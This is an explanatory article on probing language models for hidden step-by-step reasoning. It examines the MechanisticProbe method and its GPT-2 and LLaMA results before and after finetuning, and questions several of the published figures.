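# Probing language models for hidden algorithmic reasoning before and after finetuning

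## What would it mean for a language model to carry out an algorithm internally?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Some questions take several steps to answer, such as a sum with carries, a chain of deductions or a search through a list. A model can write out its steps before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought, and anyone can read them. It can also answer at once, and any steps then take place in its activations, the large arrays of numbers it computes between question and answer. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of the field by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), calls reasoning of this second kind implicit reasoning. It reports that models often bypass such reasoning and reach the answer through a statistical association or a surface pattern.

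Correct answers don't show whether a model carried out an algorithm or reached the answer some other way, so researchers look inside the network. They often use probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a chosen quantity from the network's activations. They are especially interested in comparing a model before and after finetuning, a further round of training on a narrower task, because finetuning can turn a model that fails at a problem into one that almost always solves it.

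### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short numbers, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It keeps one vector for every position in the text. A series of layers then updates these vectors, with each layer reading them, computing something and adding the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The residual stream does no processing itself, but whatever a layer adds to it stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it, so one might hope to find the result of an intermediate step there.

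Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, using several attention heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head assigns an attention weight to that position and to each one before it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the calculation. The head takes the dot product of a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each available position, divides by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, and rescales the results so that they are positive and add up to one. It then adds a blend of information from all these positions to the current position, in those proportions. An attention weight of 0.7 on the token "48" means that 70% of the head's total weight is on that token. We can't tell from the weight what information the head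 took from the token because, as Elhage and colleagues stress, where a head reads and what it copies are separate.

The layer's other part, the feedforward block (or MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers (twelve in the smallest GPT-2), so it can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before it must produce a token. Pan and colleagues treat this depth as the main bottleneck for implicit reasoning. A chain of thought gets around this limit because each token the model writes becomes input for another pass through the layers.

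### Pretraining and the kinds of finetuning

Training adjusts the weights, the numbers in the matrices that the layers multiply by. In pretraining the only aim is to predict the next token of general text, on a huge scale: Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, from an AI company, puts the leading models at upwards of a trillion weights and tens of trillions of tokens. The product is a pretrained or base model. Finetuning starts from there and uses a much smaller dataset, or a reward. ("Post-training" is the usual name for everything that comes after pretraining.)

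Finetuning methods differ in how much of the model they change. Full finetuning can change every weight, while partial finetuning changes only a chosen group, such as the attention matrices. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, low-rank updates do as well as full finetuning in reinforcement learning even at small ranks, but do worse when applied only to attention. Models that perform equally well can still differ internally. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) compared the weight matrices the two methods produce and found very different structure in them.

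Methods also differ in what the model learns from. In supervised finetuning, the trainer supplies prompts with the desired outputs, and the model learns to reproduce them token by token. This is called distillation when another model, usually a stronger one, wrote those outputs. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) adds methods that learn from preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For reasoning tasks, the reward often comes from a program that checks the attempt. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) defines the objective as choosing the weights that maximise the expected reward r(x, y) over problems x and the outputs y that the model writes for them. This reward typically depends on whether the final answer is correct, so it does not directly favour an algorithm over a rule of thumb that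 scores as well.

### One small problem

One way to find the third smallest number in the list 71, 12, 48, 90, 33 is to set aside the smallest number, 12, then the next smallest, 33, and pick the smallest of the rest, 48. A reasoning tree is a diagram of such a solution, with the inputs it needs as leaves and the results of steps as higher nodes. *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests GPT-2 on this kind of problem with longer lists, and draws the tree with two levels. For the list above, the leaves, at height 0, are 12, 33 and 48, and the root, at height 1, is 48 again, as the answer. The numbers 71 and 90 are not in the tree.

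The intermediate values are the quantities that a correct step-by-step solution must compute before reaching its answer. Here they are the smallest number, the second smallest, and the set of the three smallest, but they depend on the method. Another correct method is to count, for every number, how many others are smaller (3, 0, 2, 4 and 1, in the order of the list) and return the number whose count is two. This method never picks out the second smallest number. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) formally defines a task as a function from inputs to outputs, and an algorithm as a graph of variables, each computed from earlier ones, whose final output agrees with that function. Many graphs can agree with the same function, so a researcher who looks for the values of one method and does not find them has learned little about whether the model uses another.

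One shortcut is to return whichever number is nearest to 50. On this list it gives 48, which is right. For five numbers drawn at random between 1 and 99, it is right about three times in eight, compared with one in five for a random pick. This is because the number nearest the middle is the third smallest whenever two of the other four fall on each side of it. On lists deliberately spread evenly over the range, the shortcut is almost always right. But it never works out which numbers are the smallest. If 33 is replaced with 55, the third smallest number becomes 55, but the shortcut still returns 48.

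In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) analysed how four pretrained models, the newest from Meta's Llama 3 family, do arithmetic. They found neurons that each implement a crude rule. When the model computes 226 − 68, for example, one neuron activates because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of every answer in that range. No such rule produces 158 by itself, but many of them added together do. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models used neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums. A shortcut can therefore be anything from a single crude guess to a large set of partial rules that rarely gives a wrong answer.

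### Function, decoding and use

The weakest sense in which a model can "perform the algorithm" is that it computes the right function. The evidence for this is accuracy on new problems, which should include unusual ones. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer transformers to sort sixteen numbers until they made no mistakes on random lists. The models had learned one of two solutions, depending on their random starting weights. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some models still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of the rest dropped to zero. Only the models that relied on both layers could sort longer lists. The others also failed on runs of consecutive integers, even short ones, which almost never appear in random training lists. Models with the same perfect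 test score therefore used two different mechanisms, and those using one of them had not learned the whole function.

A stronger claim is that a probe can decode the intermediate values from inside the model. The researcher runs the frozen model on many problems, records the vector at a chosen layer and position, or the attention weights, and labels each record with the value of interest, such as whether 33 belongs to the bottom three. The researcher then trains the probe, a simple classifier that is often just a weighted sum of the entries, to predict the label, and measures its accuracy on new problems. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, uses a probe to read the nesting depth at each step of a task with nested brackets. The classifier has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the value itself. *Do Latent-CoT Models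 Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) treats the success of a low-capacity probe as evidence that the model encodes the value in an easily accessible form.

It is less clear what else a probe's success is evidence of. The number 33 appears in the prompt, so a probe that reads "33" may have found a copy. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tested four models and found that every token varied in the question left a trace at the last position of the prompt, even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence. A probe can also miss information that is present. A standard probe read a digit copied from the question with an accuracy of only 0.12 to 0.27, where guessing gives 0.10, but when Merin compared prompts that differed only in that digit, a probe recovered it most of the time in all four models. A count such as "two numbers are smaller" is a better target than the number itself because it appears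 nowhere in the prompt. However, a probe could still partly guess the count from the number, since small numbers tend to have low counts.

The strongest claim is that the model uses these values to reach its answer. Decoding cannot establish this claim, which needs evidence from causal interventions. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the streets and the ink at the factory that printed it, although people navigate using only the information about the streets. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) offers a precise account of use. On this account, a network implements an algorithm if its states can be translated into values of the algorithm's variables, and changes to its states into changes to those values, so that the effects match. If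 an experimenter alters the network, runs it and translates the outcome, the result must be what the algorithm gives after the corresponding alteration. For example, if a model solves the list problem by counting and an experimenter swaps its internal counts for 48 and 71, so that 71 now has the count of two, the model should answer 71.

Mistakes are also informative. Geiger and colleagues adopt the requirement that a representation must be able to be wrong, so a model that mistakenly swaps the counts of 33 and 48 should answer 33. Their account leaves open which translations between the network and the algorithm to allow. In one network that judged whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, no grouping of individual neurons matched the hypothesised steps, but a simple rotation of the layer's vector space revealed them. If any translation is allowed, the claim that a model carries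 out an algorithm becomes too easy to satisfy.

### What "latent" can mean

Researchers often call hidden steps or abilities latent, but the word covers three conditions that need different evidence. First, the model may hold a value that it doesn't use. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model from Alibaba, prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The model never writes the country. At the last token of the prompt, a probe read the country with an accuracy of 0.92 or more from the twelfth layer on, but replacing the model's entire state at that token did not change the answer. Second, the model may use a value without writing it. At an earlier token in the same prompts, exchanging the part of the state that encoded the country did change the answer. Third, the steps may be absent until the model learns them in training. Pan and colleagues describe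 small transformers that first memorise their training examples and only much later, and fairly suddenly, form a circuit that generalises. Calling the ability latent before that point means only that the network could learn it.

Suppose a base model fails at the list problem and the finetuned model solves it. Finetuning may have created the steps, strengthened steps that were already present but weak or unreliable, or connected existing steps to the output. If it created them, a sound probe should decode them from the base model no better than copies of the input would allow. If it strengthened them, the probe should do somewhat better than that before finetuning and much better afterwards. If it connected them, the probe should do about equally well on both models, but changing the decoded values should change the answer only in the finetuned one.

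Some evidence points towards connection. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) reports that probes on models that had only been pretrained did much better than always guessing the most common answer. Post-training typically raised probe accuracy by less than five percentage points, a small gain compared with the improvement in the models' written answers. However, probe accuracy alone cannot show that the base models lacked only a connection, and other work points towards creation. In a study that Pan and colleagues review, pretrained models given distracting statements guessed plausible answers, but after finetuning they retrieved the intermediate entities one after another.

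## How can a reasoning tree be recovered from a model's attention?

Comparing a model before and after finetuning requires a measurement that applies to both versions in the same way. Hou and colleagues built one, called MechanisticProbe, which tries to recover the reasoning tree of the correct solution (G) using only the attention weights that the model computes while processing a problem (A). The experimenter specifies the tree, so a good score means that the attention contains information about that particular solution.

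### Three tasks with shallow trees

The simplest task is the list problem from the previous section, with sixteen numbers instead of five. Hou and colleagues used only numbers that GPT-2 encodes as single tokens, so each token is one candidate node for the tree. The leaves are the k smallest numbers, and the root is the k-th smallest. For each k from 1 to 8, they finetuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on 980,000 random lists. The prompt contains only the list, because k is fixed for each copy. A finetuned copy has learned which rank to return, but the prompt gives pretrained GPT-2 no indication of k, or even that there is a question.

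ProofWriter is a dataset of small theories in plain English. Each theory contains facts, such as "Erin is cold", and rules, such as "If someone is cold then they are rough", and the model must judge whether a further statement is true. The nodes of the tree are the input statements that the proof needs, not the conclusion. In the proof that Erin is rough, the fact is at height 0 and the rule is at height 1. The largest problems contain 24 statements, most of them distractors.

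Hou and colleagues kept only the ProofWriter problems with trees of depth 0 or 1, about 70% of the data, because deeper trees are ambiguous. Suppose Erin is cold, cold people are rough, and rough people are white. The annotated tree applies the two rules to Erin one after the other. A model could instead combine the rules into "cold people are white" and then apply that to Erin, which would give the statements different heights. Nobody knows which order the model uses, so the annotated heights might not match its reasoning.

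The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) consists of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. It does not include reasoning trees, so the researchers used about 1,000 of its questions that others had annotated with trees of depth 1 or 2. For both language tasks, they used Meta's LLaMA model with seven billion parameters and put four solved examples in the prompt. On ProofWriter, they also tested a copy with only the attention parameters finetuned. The ARC subset was too small for finetuning.

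In all three tasks, the tree has exactly one node at each height above 0, so knowing which statements belong to the tree and at what height is enough to draw it. The drawback of this simple structure is that most of the trees describe one selection followed by a single step.

### Reducing the attention weights

A model with L layers and H heads has L × H × |T|² attention weights for a text of |T| tokens, one for every layer, head and pair of tokens. GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, so an input of sixteen numbers gives 12 × 12 × 16² = 36,864 weights. LLaMA has 32 layers of 32 heads, so a text of only 100 tokens gives more than ten million. Many of these weights are redundant, and the probe has to stay simple, so Hou and colleagues reduce the data in several steps.

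They first kept only the attention from the last token to itself and the tokens before it. The model predicts the answer from the last token's final vector, so whatever the answer depends on must reach that position. This leaves L × H × |T| entries, or 2,304 for GPT-2. As a check, they plotted the full attention for k = 2 and drew the same conclusions. The restriction can still miss work that a model does at earlier positions. In Merin's prompts about capital cities, for example, the copy of the country that affected the answer was at an earlier token.

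Next they averaged over the heads in each layer, a common simplification in studies of attention. For GPT-2, this leaves 12 × 16 = 192 values, one per layer for each of the 16 numbers in the list. The probe receives no other inputs.

LLaMA needed two further reductions. An English statement has several tokens, so Hou and colleagues treated each statement as one node and pooled the attention weights between its tokens and those of the question. They therefore used attention from the whole question, not just the last token. Their printed formula takes the maximum over the tokens of both the statement and the question, but according to their text, they took the mean within a statement and the maximum only over the question, because a maximum cannot separate statements that share many words. Their code, *MechanisticProbe* (2023), follows the text for LLaMA with four examples, so the formula is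 probably a misprint.

The last reduction removes layers that the task does not need. Going from the top layer down, the researchers disabled each layer's attention in turn and left it disabled if the total loss of accuracy stayed below 5%. With four examples in the prompt, LLaMA did not need attention in 13 of its 32 layers on ProofWriter and in 15 on ARC. The finetuned model did not need it in 18 layers on ProofWriter. That leaves 19 values to describe a ProofWriter statement in the original model and 14 in the finetuned one, and they come from partly different layers.

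A well-known alternative follows attention through all the layers to estimate how much of each input token ends up in the last vector. Hou and colleagues rejected it for deep models and proved why it fails. Later tokens can always attend to the first token, and attention weights are never exactly zero. If every position puts at least a share ε of its attention on the first token in every layer, all the other tokens together contribute at most (1 − ε)^L after L layers. With ε = 0.05 and 32 layers, that is at most 19%, so the first token accounts for at least 81% whatever the problem is. The proof assumes one head per layer and leaves out the residual stream, so it applies more closely to the accumulation method than to a real transformer.

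### Selection and height

A tree determines its own set of nodes, V. The probability of the tree given the reduced attention A therefore splits into two factors:

P(G | A) = P(V | A) · P(G | V, A)

The factor P(V | A) corresponds to selection, in which the probe predicts whether each statement or number belongs to the tree. The factor P(G | V, A) corresponds to ordering, in which the probe predicts the height of each node. The experimenter supplies the true nodes for ordering, so that task contains no distractors. A model could therefore do well on height even if its attention hardly separates useful statements from useless ones. Hou and colleagues report the two results separately and never multiply them together.

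For both tasks, the researchers used a k-nearest-neighbour classifier (this k is unrelated to the rank in the list problem). It has no weights to train. It stores labelled examples, finds those closest to a new example and takes a vote among their labels. In the *MechanisticProbe* code, eight neighbours vote and closer ones count for more. To predict whether 33 is among the three smallest numbers in a list, the classifier compares the twelve attention values of 33 with those of numbers from other lists. It predicts yes if the nearest ones were mostly among the three smallest in their own lists. It never receives the numbers themselves, so it cannot sort them. The researchers preferred it because a classifier with trainable weights might have learned more of the task.

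### Computing S_P1 and S_P2

Accuracy would be a misleading measure of selection. For k = 1, a probe that always predicts "not in the tree" is right for 15 of 16 numbers (94%). Hou and colleagues used the macro-averaged F1 score. For each class, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are right) and recall (the share of the class that the probe finds). The macro average gives every class the same weight, however rare it is. A probe that always predicts "not in the tree" gets an F1 of 96.8 for the common class and 0 for the rare one, which average to 48.4. The researchers measured 48.38 on a GPT-2 with random weights, which suggests that its attention contained almost no information that the probe could use.

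They used this randomly initialised network as a baseline and rescaled the F1 scores, so that 0 means no better than the random network and 1 means perfect:

S_P1 = [F1(V | A) − F1(V | A_rand)] / [1 − F1(V | A_rand)]

S_P2 = [F1(G | V, A) − F1(G | V, A_rand)] / [1 − F1(G | V, A_rand)]

Here A_rand is the attention of the random network, reduced in the same way. S_P1 measures selection and S_P2 measures height. For k = 4, the F1 for selection is 47.42 with the random network, 58.32 with pretrained GPT-2 and 93.87 with the finetuned copy. In percentages, this gives:

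- Pretrained: (58.32 − 47.42) / (100 − 47.42) = 10.90 / 52.58 = 20.73%
- Finetuned: (93.87 − 47.42) / (100 − 47.42) = 46.45 / 52.58 = 88.34%

A score of 20.73 means that pretrained attention closed about a fifth of the gap between the random network's result and a perfect one, not that the probe classified 21% of the numbers correctly.

Hou and colleagues give the range of both scores as 0 to 1, but the formulas allow negative values. For k = 7, the F1 for height is 51.75 with the random network and 51.11 with pretrained GPT-2, so S_P2 is −0.64 / 48.25, or −1.3%, where the published table has "< 1". A small negative score means that the trained network did slightly worse than the random one, most likely by chance. The discrepancy is larger for k = 5. The published F1 values, 54.86 for the random network and 55.48 for pretrained GPT-2, give an S_P2 of 1.4, but the table has 13.81. The finetuned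 score for k = 5 is consistent with the same random baseline, so the error must be in the pretrained F1 or the pretrained score.

The baseline also matters because raw scores can look impressive even for a random network, which reaches an F1 of 73.18 on height for k = 2. The code may explain this score. It gives each node two labels, one for being in the tree and one for being the root, and scores the probe on both. Every number in the height task is in the tree, so the F1 for that label is always 100. If the published figures came from this code, the F1 for the root label alone is 2 × 73.18 − 100 = 46.36, about what random guessing between two numbers would give. The in-tree label's constant contribution cancels out of S_P2, which therefore measures only how well the probe finds the root. For k = 7, the same calculation gives a root F1 of 3.50 for the random network and 2.22 for the pretrained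 one, so the probe almost never found the root in either.

The LLaMA scores are harder to interpret. In the released code, the random LLaMA is given no solved examples and keeps all 32 layers, and the code averages over the question's tokens instead of taking the maximum. The difference between LLaMA and its baseline therefore reflects this processing as well as training. When a ProofWriter problem has only two statements, the random network identifies their heights perfectly, so S_P2 is zero divided by zero, but the published value is 100.

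In ProofWriter, a node's height also correlates with its sentence type. In a tree of depth 1, the nodes at height 0 are facts and the node at height 1 is a rule. A model could therefore produce a high S_P2 by attending differently to sentences that contain "if", without combining the facts and the rule. Subtracting a random network's score does not remove this problem, because a random network has not learned to distinguish the two types of sentence.

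### What averaged attention weights miss

Heads in the same layer can do different jobs, and averaging their attention hides this. Suppose one head gives 0.8 of its attention to the number 12 and none to 33, while a second head does the reverse. The average is 0.4 for each number, the same as if both heads gave 0.4 to each, so the probe cannot distinguish the two cases. Averaging can also hide a single specialised head. If one of GPT-2's twelve heads gives 0.9 of its attention to a number and the others give it none, the average is 0.075, barely above the 0.0625 that the number would get if every head spread its attention evenly over the list. Hou and colleagues list the averaging among their limitations, and think it matters most for shallow models with many heads. *ATTNPO* (2026), a method for making written reasoning more efficient, works with individual heads instead, and picks out "Key-Focus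 Heads" by comparing how much attention each head gives to essential and to redundant steps in the same solution.

Attention weights also don't show what a head copies from each token, which is a "value" vector scaled by the weight on that token. A large weight on a very short value vector has little effect. This is common with attention sinks, which are tokens, often the first in the text, that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the first token's value vector was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head. The direction of a value vector also matters. *Contribution Weights* (2026) found that the sink's value vector pointed against those of the other tokens, so attention to the sink partly cancelled their contributions.

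The size of the effect varies between models. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that, in models that process both images and text and whose layers all attend to the whole input, the sinks within an image took 29% to 77% of the attention on that image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the size of the output. Google's Gemma 4 has layers that attend only to a limited window, and there the image sinks had value vectors of ordinary length and did affect the output. The same attention pattern can therefore have little effect on the output in one model and a large effect in another, and finetuning could in principle change the value vectors without changing the pattern. MechanisticProbe would not detect such a change. It may also pick up sinks directly in the list task, where the first token of the text is one of the sixteen candidates.

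Restricting the data to the last token does not guarantee relevance either. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) measures attention from the token that produces the answer in models that reason through unwritten "thought" tokens. It treats this attention as epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the computation without explaining it. Hou and colleagues recognised the general problem and ran a causal test, separate from the probe, of whether disabling heads harmed GPT-2's answers.

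### Probes on activations

A more basic limit is that attention weights can only refer to tokens in the text. When the model answers immediately, the conclusion "Erin is rough" never appears in the text, so no attention weight can represent it. MechanisticProbe recovers which inputs a solution needs and how they are arranged, but not the intermediate values. Researchers look for those values by training probes on the residual stream. These probes take a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries, compared with about a dozen for MechanisticProbe. The larger input makes them more sensitive but also gives them more ways to succeed for the wrong reason.

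*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* trained probes to predict the nesting depth of brackets (stack depth), the truth value of the conclusion in a logic task, and the type of operation, such as addition, in arithmetic word problems. The probes were logistic regressions, trained at every layer on the activations at the end of each written step. They reached accuracies of 75% to 82% for stack depth, about 92% for truth value and 71% to 82% for operation type. However, the written steps in the bracket task state the current depth, so the probe may have detected a number that the model had just processed as text. Applying such a probe to written steps does not by itself reveal hidden steps.

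Activation probes can also target the shape of the solution, as MechanisticProbe does. In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) returned to ProofWriter with newer models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They used graphs up to depth 5 in which intermediate conclusions are nodes and one result can feed several later steps. They put each node's sentence after the facts and rules, averaged the model's activations over that sentence, and trained linear probes to predict the node's depth, its distance from other nodes and its direct links to them. In the 14-billion-parameter model, all three probes worked best around layer 25, and much worse when the researchers left out the facts and rules. This setup covers the intermediate conclusions that MechanisticProbe has to skip, but the researchers supply those conclusions, so it tests whether the model can place a given conclusion in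 the graph. To get closer to the model's own reasoning, the researchers also read activations at the points where the model mentioned a node in its written solution.

The results also depend on which property of the tree the probe predicts. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave models small binary trees and asked for the path between two nodes. They looked for a linear map B that makes the distance between two nodes' activations, ‖Bx₁ − Bx₂‖, match the number of edges between the nodes, and for a single direction that gives each node's depth. Probes trained on trees of depth 1 and 2 recovered distances well in trees of depth 3 and 4, but the correlation for node depth fell to between 0.2 and 0.3. Dawes and colleagues suggest that a model can represent distance by comparing two nodes, but needs a stable reference to the root to represent depth. S_P2 is a score for height,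 so it may depend more on the particular trees used than a score for distance would.

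## What did finetuning change in GPT-2 and LLaMA?

Hou and colleagues, who presented their results in December 2023, found that finetuning made the reasoning tree far easier to recover from GPT-2's attention, and in most cases somewhat easier to recover from LLaMA's. They concluded that the finetuned models solve these problems by following the tree. Their measurements support part of that conclusion, but the comparison between the pretrained and finetuned models has several flaws. The results are also mainly of historical interest, because both models are now old and weak.

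### GPT-2 on lists of sixteen numbers

The researchers trained each copy of GPT-2 for two passes through its 980,000 lists and kept 10,000 other lists for testing. They trained it to predict only the token after each list, which was the k-th smallest number. The training data didn't mark the other small numbers, so if a finetuned copy attends to them, it probably does so because this helps it find the answer.

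To compute S_P1, the *MechanisticProbe* code stores the numbers from 32 of 1,024 test lists as labelled examples and tests the classifier on the other 992. It then swaps the two groups and averages the two F1 scores. The table gives the results in percentages. Pretrained GPT-2 had an accuracy of 0.00% for every k.

| k | S_P1, pretrained | S_P1, finetuned | S_P2, pretrained | S_P2, finetuned | Accuracy, finetuned |
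|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.09 | 92.94 | – | – | 99.63 |
| 2 | 5.88 | 93.71 | 20.65 | 98.05 | 99.42 |
| 3 | 13.48 | 91.62 | 13.59 | 95.76 | 98.23 |
| 4 | 20.73 | 88.34 | 8.04 | 92.52 | 94.89 |
| 5 | 24.15 | 87.54 | 13.81 | 88.17 | 93.38 |
| 6 | 24.82 | 86.89 | 11.18 | 95.06 | 92.62 |
| 7 | 25.87 | 76.61 | < 1 | 91.56 | 91.37 |
| 8 | 22.30 | 78.73 | 1.06 | 93.93 | 91.29 |

For k = 1 the tree is a single number, so there is no height to predict. Two S_P2 values conflict with the published F1 scores. The pretrained value for k = 5 should probably be 1.4. For the finetuned value at k = 7, the F1 scores give 94.9, but the F1 score for k = 7 is identical to the one for k = 6, so it may be a copying error. Neither discrepancy changes the overall result.

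The accuracy of exactly zero is odd, because a model that named a random number from the list would be right about 6% of the time. The way the code scores answers may explain it. GPT-2 uses different tokens for "48" with and without a space before it. Every number in the list except the first has the space, but the code accepts only the token without it. If the published figure came from this code, pretrained GPT-2 would have scored zero even if it had continued every list with the right number.

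The input does not contain k, so the pretrained model's attention to a given list is the same in all eight rows, and only the labels change. The model's S_P1 rises from about 6 to 26 as the tree grows to cover up to half of the list, probably because pretrained attention varies slightly with the size of a number. In layer 11, for example, the averaged attention plots often show the largest number receiving slightly more attention than the others. Such a weak signal helps more in separating the lower half of a list from the upper half than in finding the smallest number.

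Size alone can also explain a large part of the finetuned scores. The code draws the numbers uniformly from a pool of 512. If attention revealed only whether a number was in the lower half of that pool, regardless of the rest of the list, a probe for k = 8 could classify every such number as part of the tree. It would misclassify about 1.6 of the 16 numbers on average, giving an F1 of about 90 and an S_P1 of about 80, compared with the finetuned model's S_P1 of 78.73. For k = 7, the best cutoff of this kind also gives about 80, against a measured 76.61. The model did much better than a cutoff for small k, scoring 92.94 against about 63 for k = 1 and 88.34 against about 79 for k = 4. The S_P1 scores are therefore good evidence that attention reflects rank within the list when k is small, but not when k is 7 or 8. The copies finetuned for k = 7 and k = 8 must still compare the numbers somewhere,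 since they gave the correct number more than 91% of the time.

### The order of the layers

To find out where in the network this information appears, Hou and colleagues gave the probe the attention of the first layer only, then of the first two layers, and so on up to all twelve. In the finetuned copies, S_P1 rose quickly in the first few layers and then slowly, while S_P2 became high only at layer 10. Plots of the average attention, with the numbers sorted by size, show the same sequence, with the lower layers attending to the k smallest numbers and the top layers to the k-th smallest. The researchers concluded that GPT-2 solves the task in two steps, first selecting the k smallest numbers and then choosing among them.

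The tree predicts this order, so the result supports their account. The second half of the evidence is weaker, though, because the answer is one of the tokens in the list, and a transformer can output it by attending to it in a late layer and copying it. Any model that answers this way will have a high S_P2, however it identified the number. The jump at layer 10 therefore shows when the last token begins to single out the answer, but not how the model identified it.

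A ranking task also doesn't require the two steps in the tree. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer with no feedforward part that learned to sort lists. After writing each number, it finds the next by attending to the smallest larger number in the list, so it never has to gather the k smallest numbers as a group. GPT-2 has to answer without writing out the smaller numbers first, so it could not use quite the same method. But the example shows that the tree is a hypothesis about the method, which the task alone cannot confirm.

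### Longer lists

The researchers then made the task harder, with lists of 64 numbers and k from 1 to 32. The finetuned copies' accuracy fell smoothly from nearly 100% to around 15%. The probe score S_P2 dropped to zero when k was around 20, while the other probe score, S_P1, stayed above 30% throughout. Hou and colleagues take this to mean that the model performs the steps in sequence and that the second step fails first when the task exceeds the model's capacity.

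Alternatively, the model may keep only rough information about size. An S_P1 of 30 is not much higher than pretrained GPT-2 reached on the shorter lists without any training on the task. For k = 32, always returning the number nearest the middle of the pool would give about 10% accuracy, compared with 1.6% for a random pick from the 64 numbers. A finetuned model could therefore get most of the way to the remaining 15% accuracy with a shortcut like the one described for five numbers. In that case, it would only be estimating where the answer should lie, not failing at a second step. The probe scores fit both explanations.

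Accuracy on these longer lists also depended on the size of the model and of the number pool. GPT-2 Medium was more accurate at large k than the standard small GPT-2, which was more accurate than a distilled version. The small GPT-2 also improved when the lists came from a pool of 256 or 384 numbers instead of 512. A smaller pool does not change the comparisons needed to rank 64 numbers, but it gives the model fewer tokens to learn to order and makes the answer easier to guess. The researchers measured only accuracy in these experiments, so they cannot tell these two effects apart.

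### Finetuning only some of the weights

For k = 2, the researchers compared four ways of finetuning GPT-2. Training all the weights gave an accuracy of 99.42%, training only the attention parameters gave 99.31%, training only the feedforward (MLP) parameters gave 94.11%, and training only the bias terms (constants the model adds after multiplying by a matrix) gave 76.84%. The first three models had about the same scores on both probes. Their attention patterns also looked alike, while those of the bias-tuned model differed somewhat.

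The feedforward result is the most interesting of these because the attention patterns in that copy changed almost as they did under full finetuning, even though the matrices that compute attention kept their pretrained values. This is possible because attention also depends on the vectors in the residual stream, which the feedforward parts alter. So the pretrained attention matrices could already produce the pattern that the probe detects, given suitable inputs.

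The bias result supports the same conclusion, since bias terms make up less than a thousandth of GPT-2's weights and training only them was enough for three correct answers in four. The *MechanisticProbe* code has no option for training bias terms, but it has one for layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors between steps. The fourth copy may have been finetuned on those parameters instead, which are even fewer. Both results suggest that finetuning relied heavily on what GPT-2 had learned in pretraining, but they do not show that the pretrained model already had a procedure for ranking numbers.

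### LLaMA on ProofWriter and ARC

The original LLaMA's accuracy depended heavily on the number of solved examples in the prompt. On problems of depth 0, where one of the statements directly answers the question, its accuracy was 50.07% with no examples, 75.58% with two, 81.72% with four and 54.26% with eight. Guessing gives about 50%. Hou and colleagues used four examples because that worked best, and compared this "four-shot" model with the finetuned copy, which solved every test problem.

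The next table shows the results on ProofWriter, again in percentages. At depth 1 the tree contains two statements, so a problem with 24 statements has 22 distractors.

| Depth | Statements | Accuracy, four-shot | S_P1, four-shot | S_P1, finetuned | S_P2, four-shot | S_P2, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all sizes | 81.72 | 57.21 | 49.08 | – | – |
| 1 | 2 | 94.81 | – | – | 100 | 100 |
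| 1 | 4 | 95.12 | 44.83 | 48.14 | 93.34 | 96.22 |
| 1 | 8 | 92.19 | 27.39 | 40.09 | 83.75 | 96.44 |
| 1 | 12 | 90.53 | 26.23 | 32.70 | 77.58 | 93.45 |
| 1 | 16 | 89.55 | 17.18 | 21.07 | 77.85 | 89.31 |
| 1 | 20 | 88.38 | 11.10 | 15.84 | 79.99 | 94.11 |
| 1 | 24 | 86.13 | 9.39 | 17.33 | 80.32 | 94.42 |

At depth 0, the paper's table shows S_P1 falling from 57.21 to 49.08 after finetuning, while accuracy rose from 81.72% to 100%. This contradicts the researchers' statement that the finetuned model always has higher probe scores than the four-shot model. The underlying F1 score also fell, from 77.79 to 73.57, so the lower S_P1 is not a misprint. Depth 0 is the simplest case, in which selecting the right statement is almost the whole task. The finetuned model answered every question correctly, even though its attention was a slightly less reliable guide to which statement it needed.

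At depth 1, finetuning raised S_P1 by 3 to 13 points, but both versions' scores fell steeply as the number of distractors grew. With 24 statements, the finetuned model still answered every problem correctly, although its S_P1 was only 17.33. Its F1 for selection was 57.34, against 48.40 for a random network. The finetuned model must have distinguished the useful statements from the others in some way that the averaged attention hardly shows.

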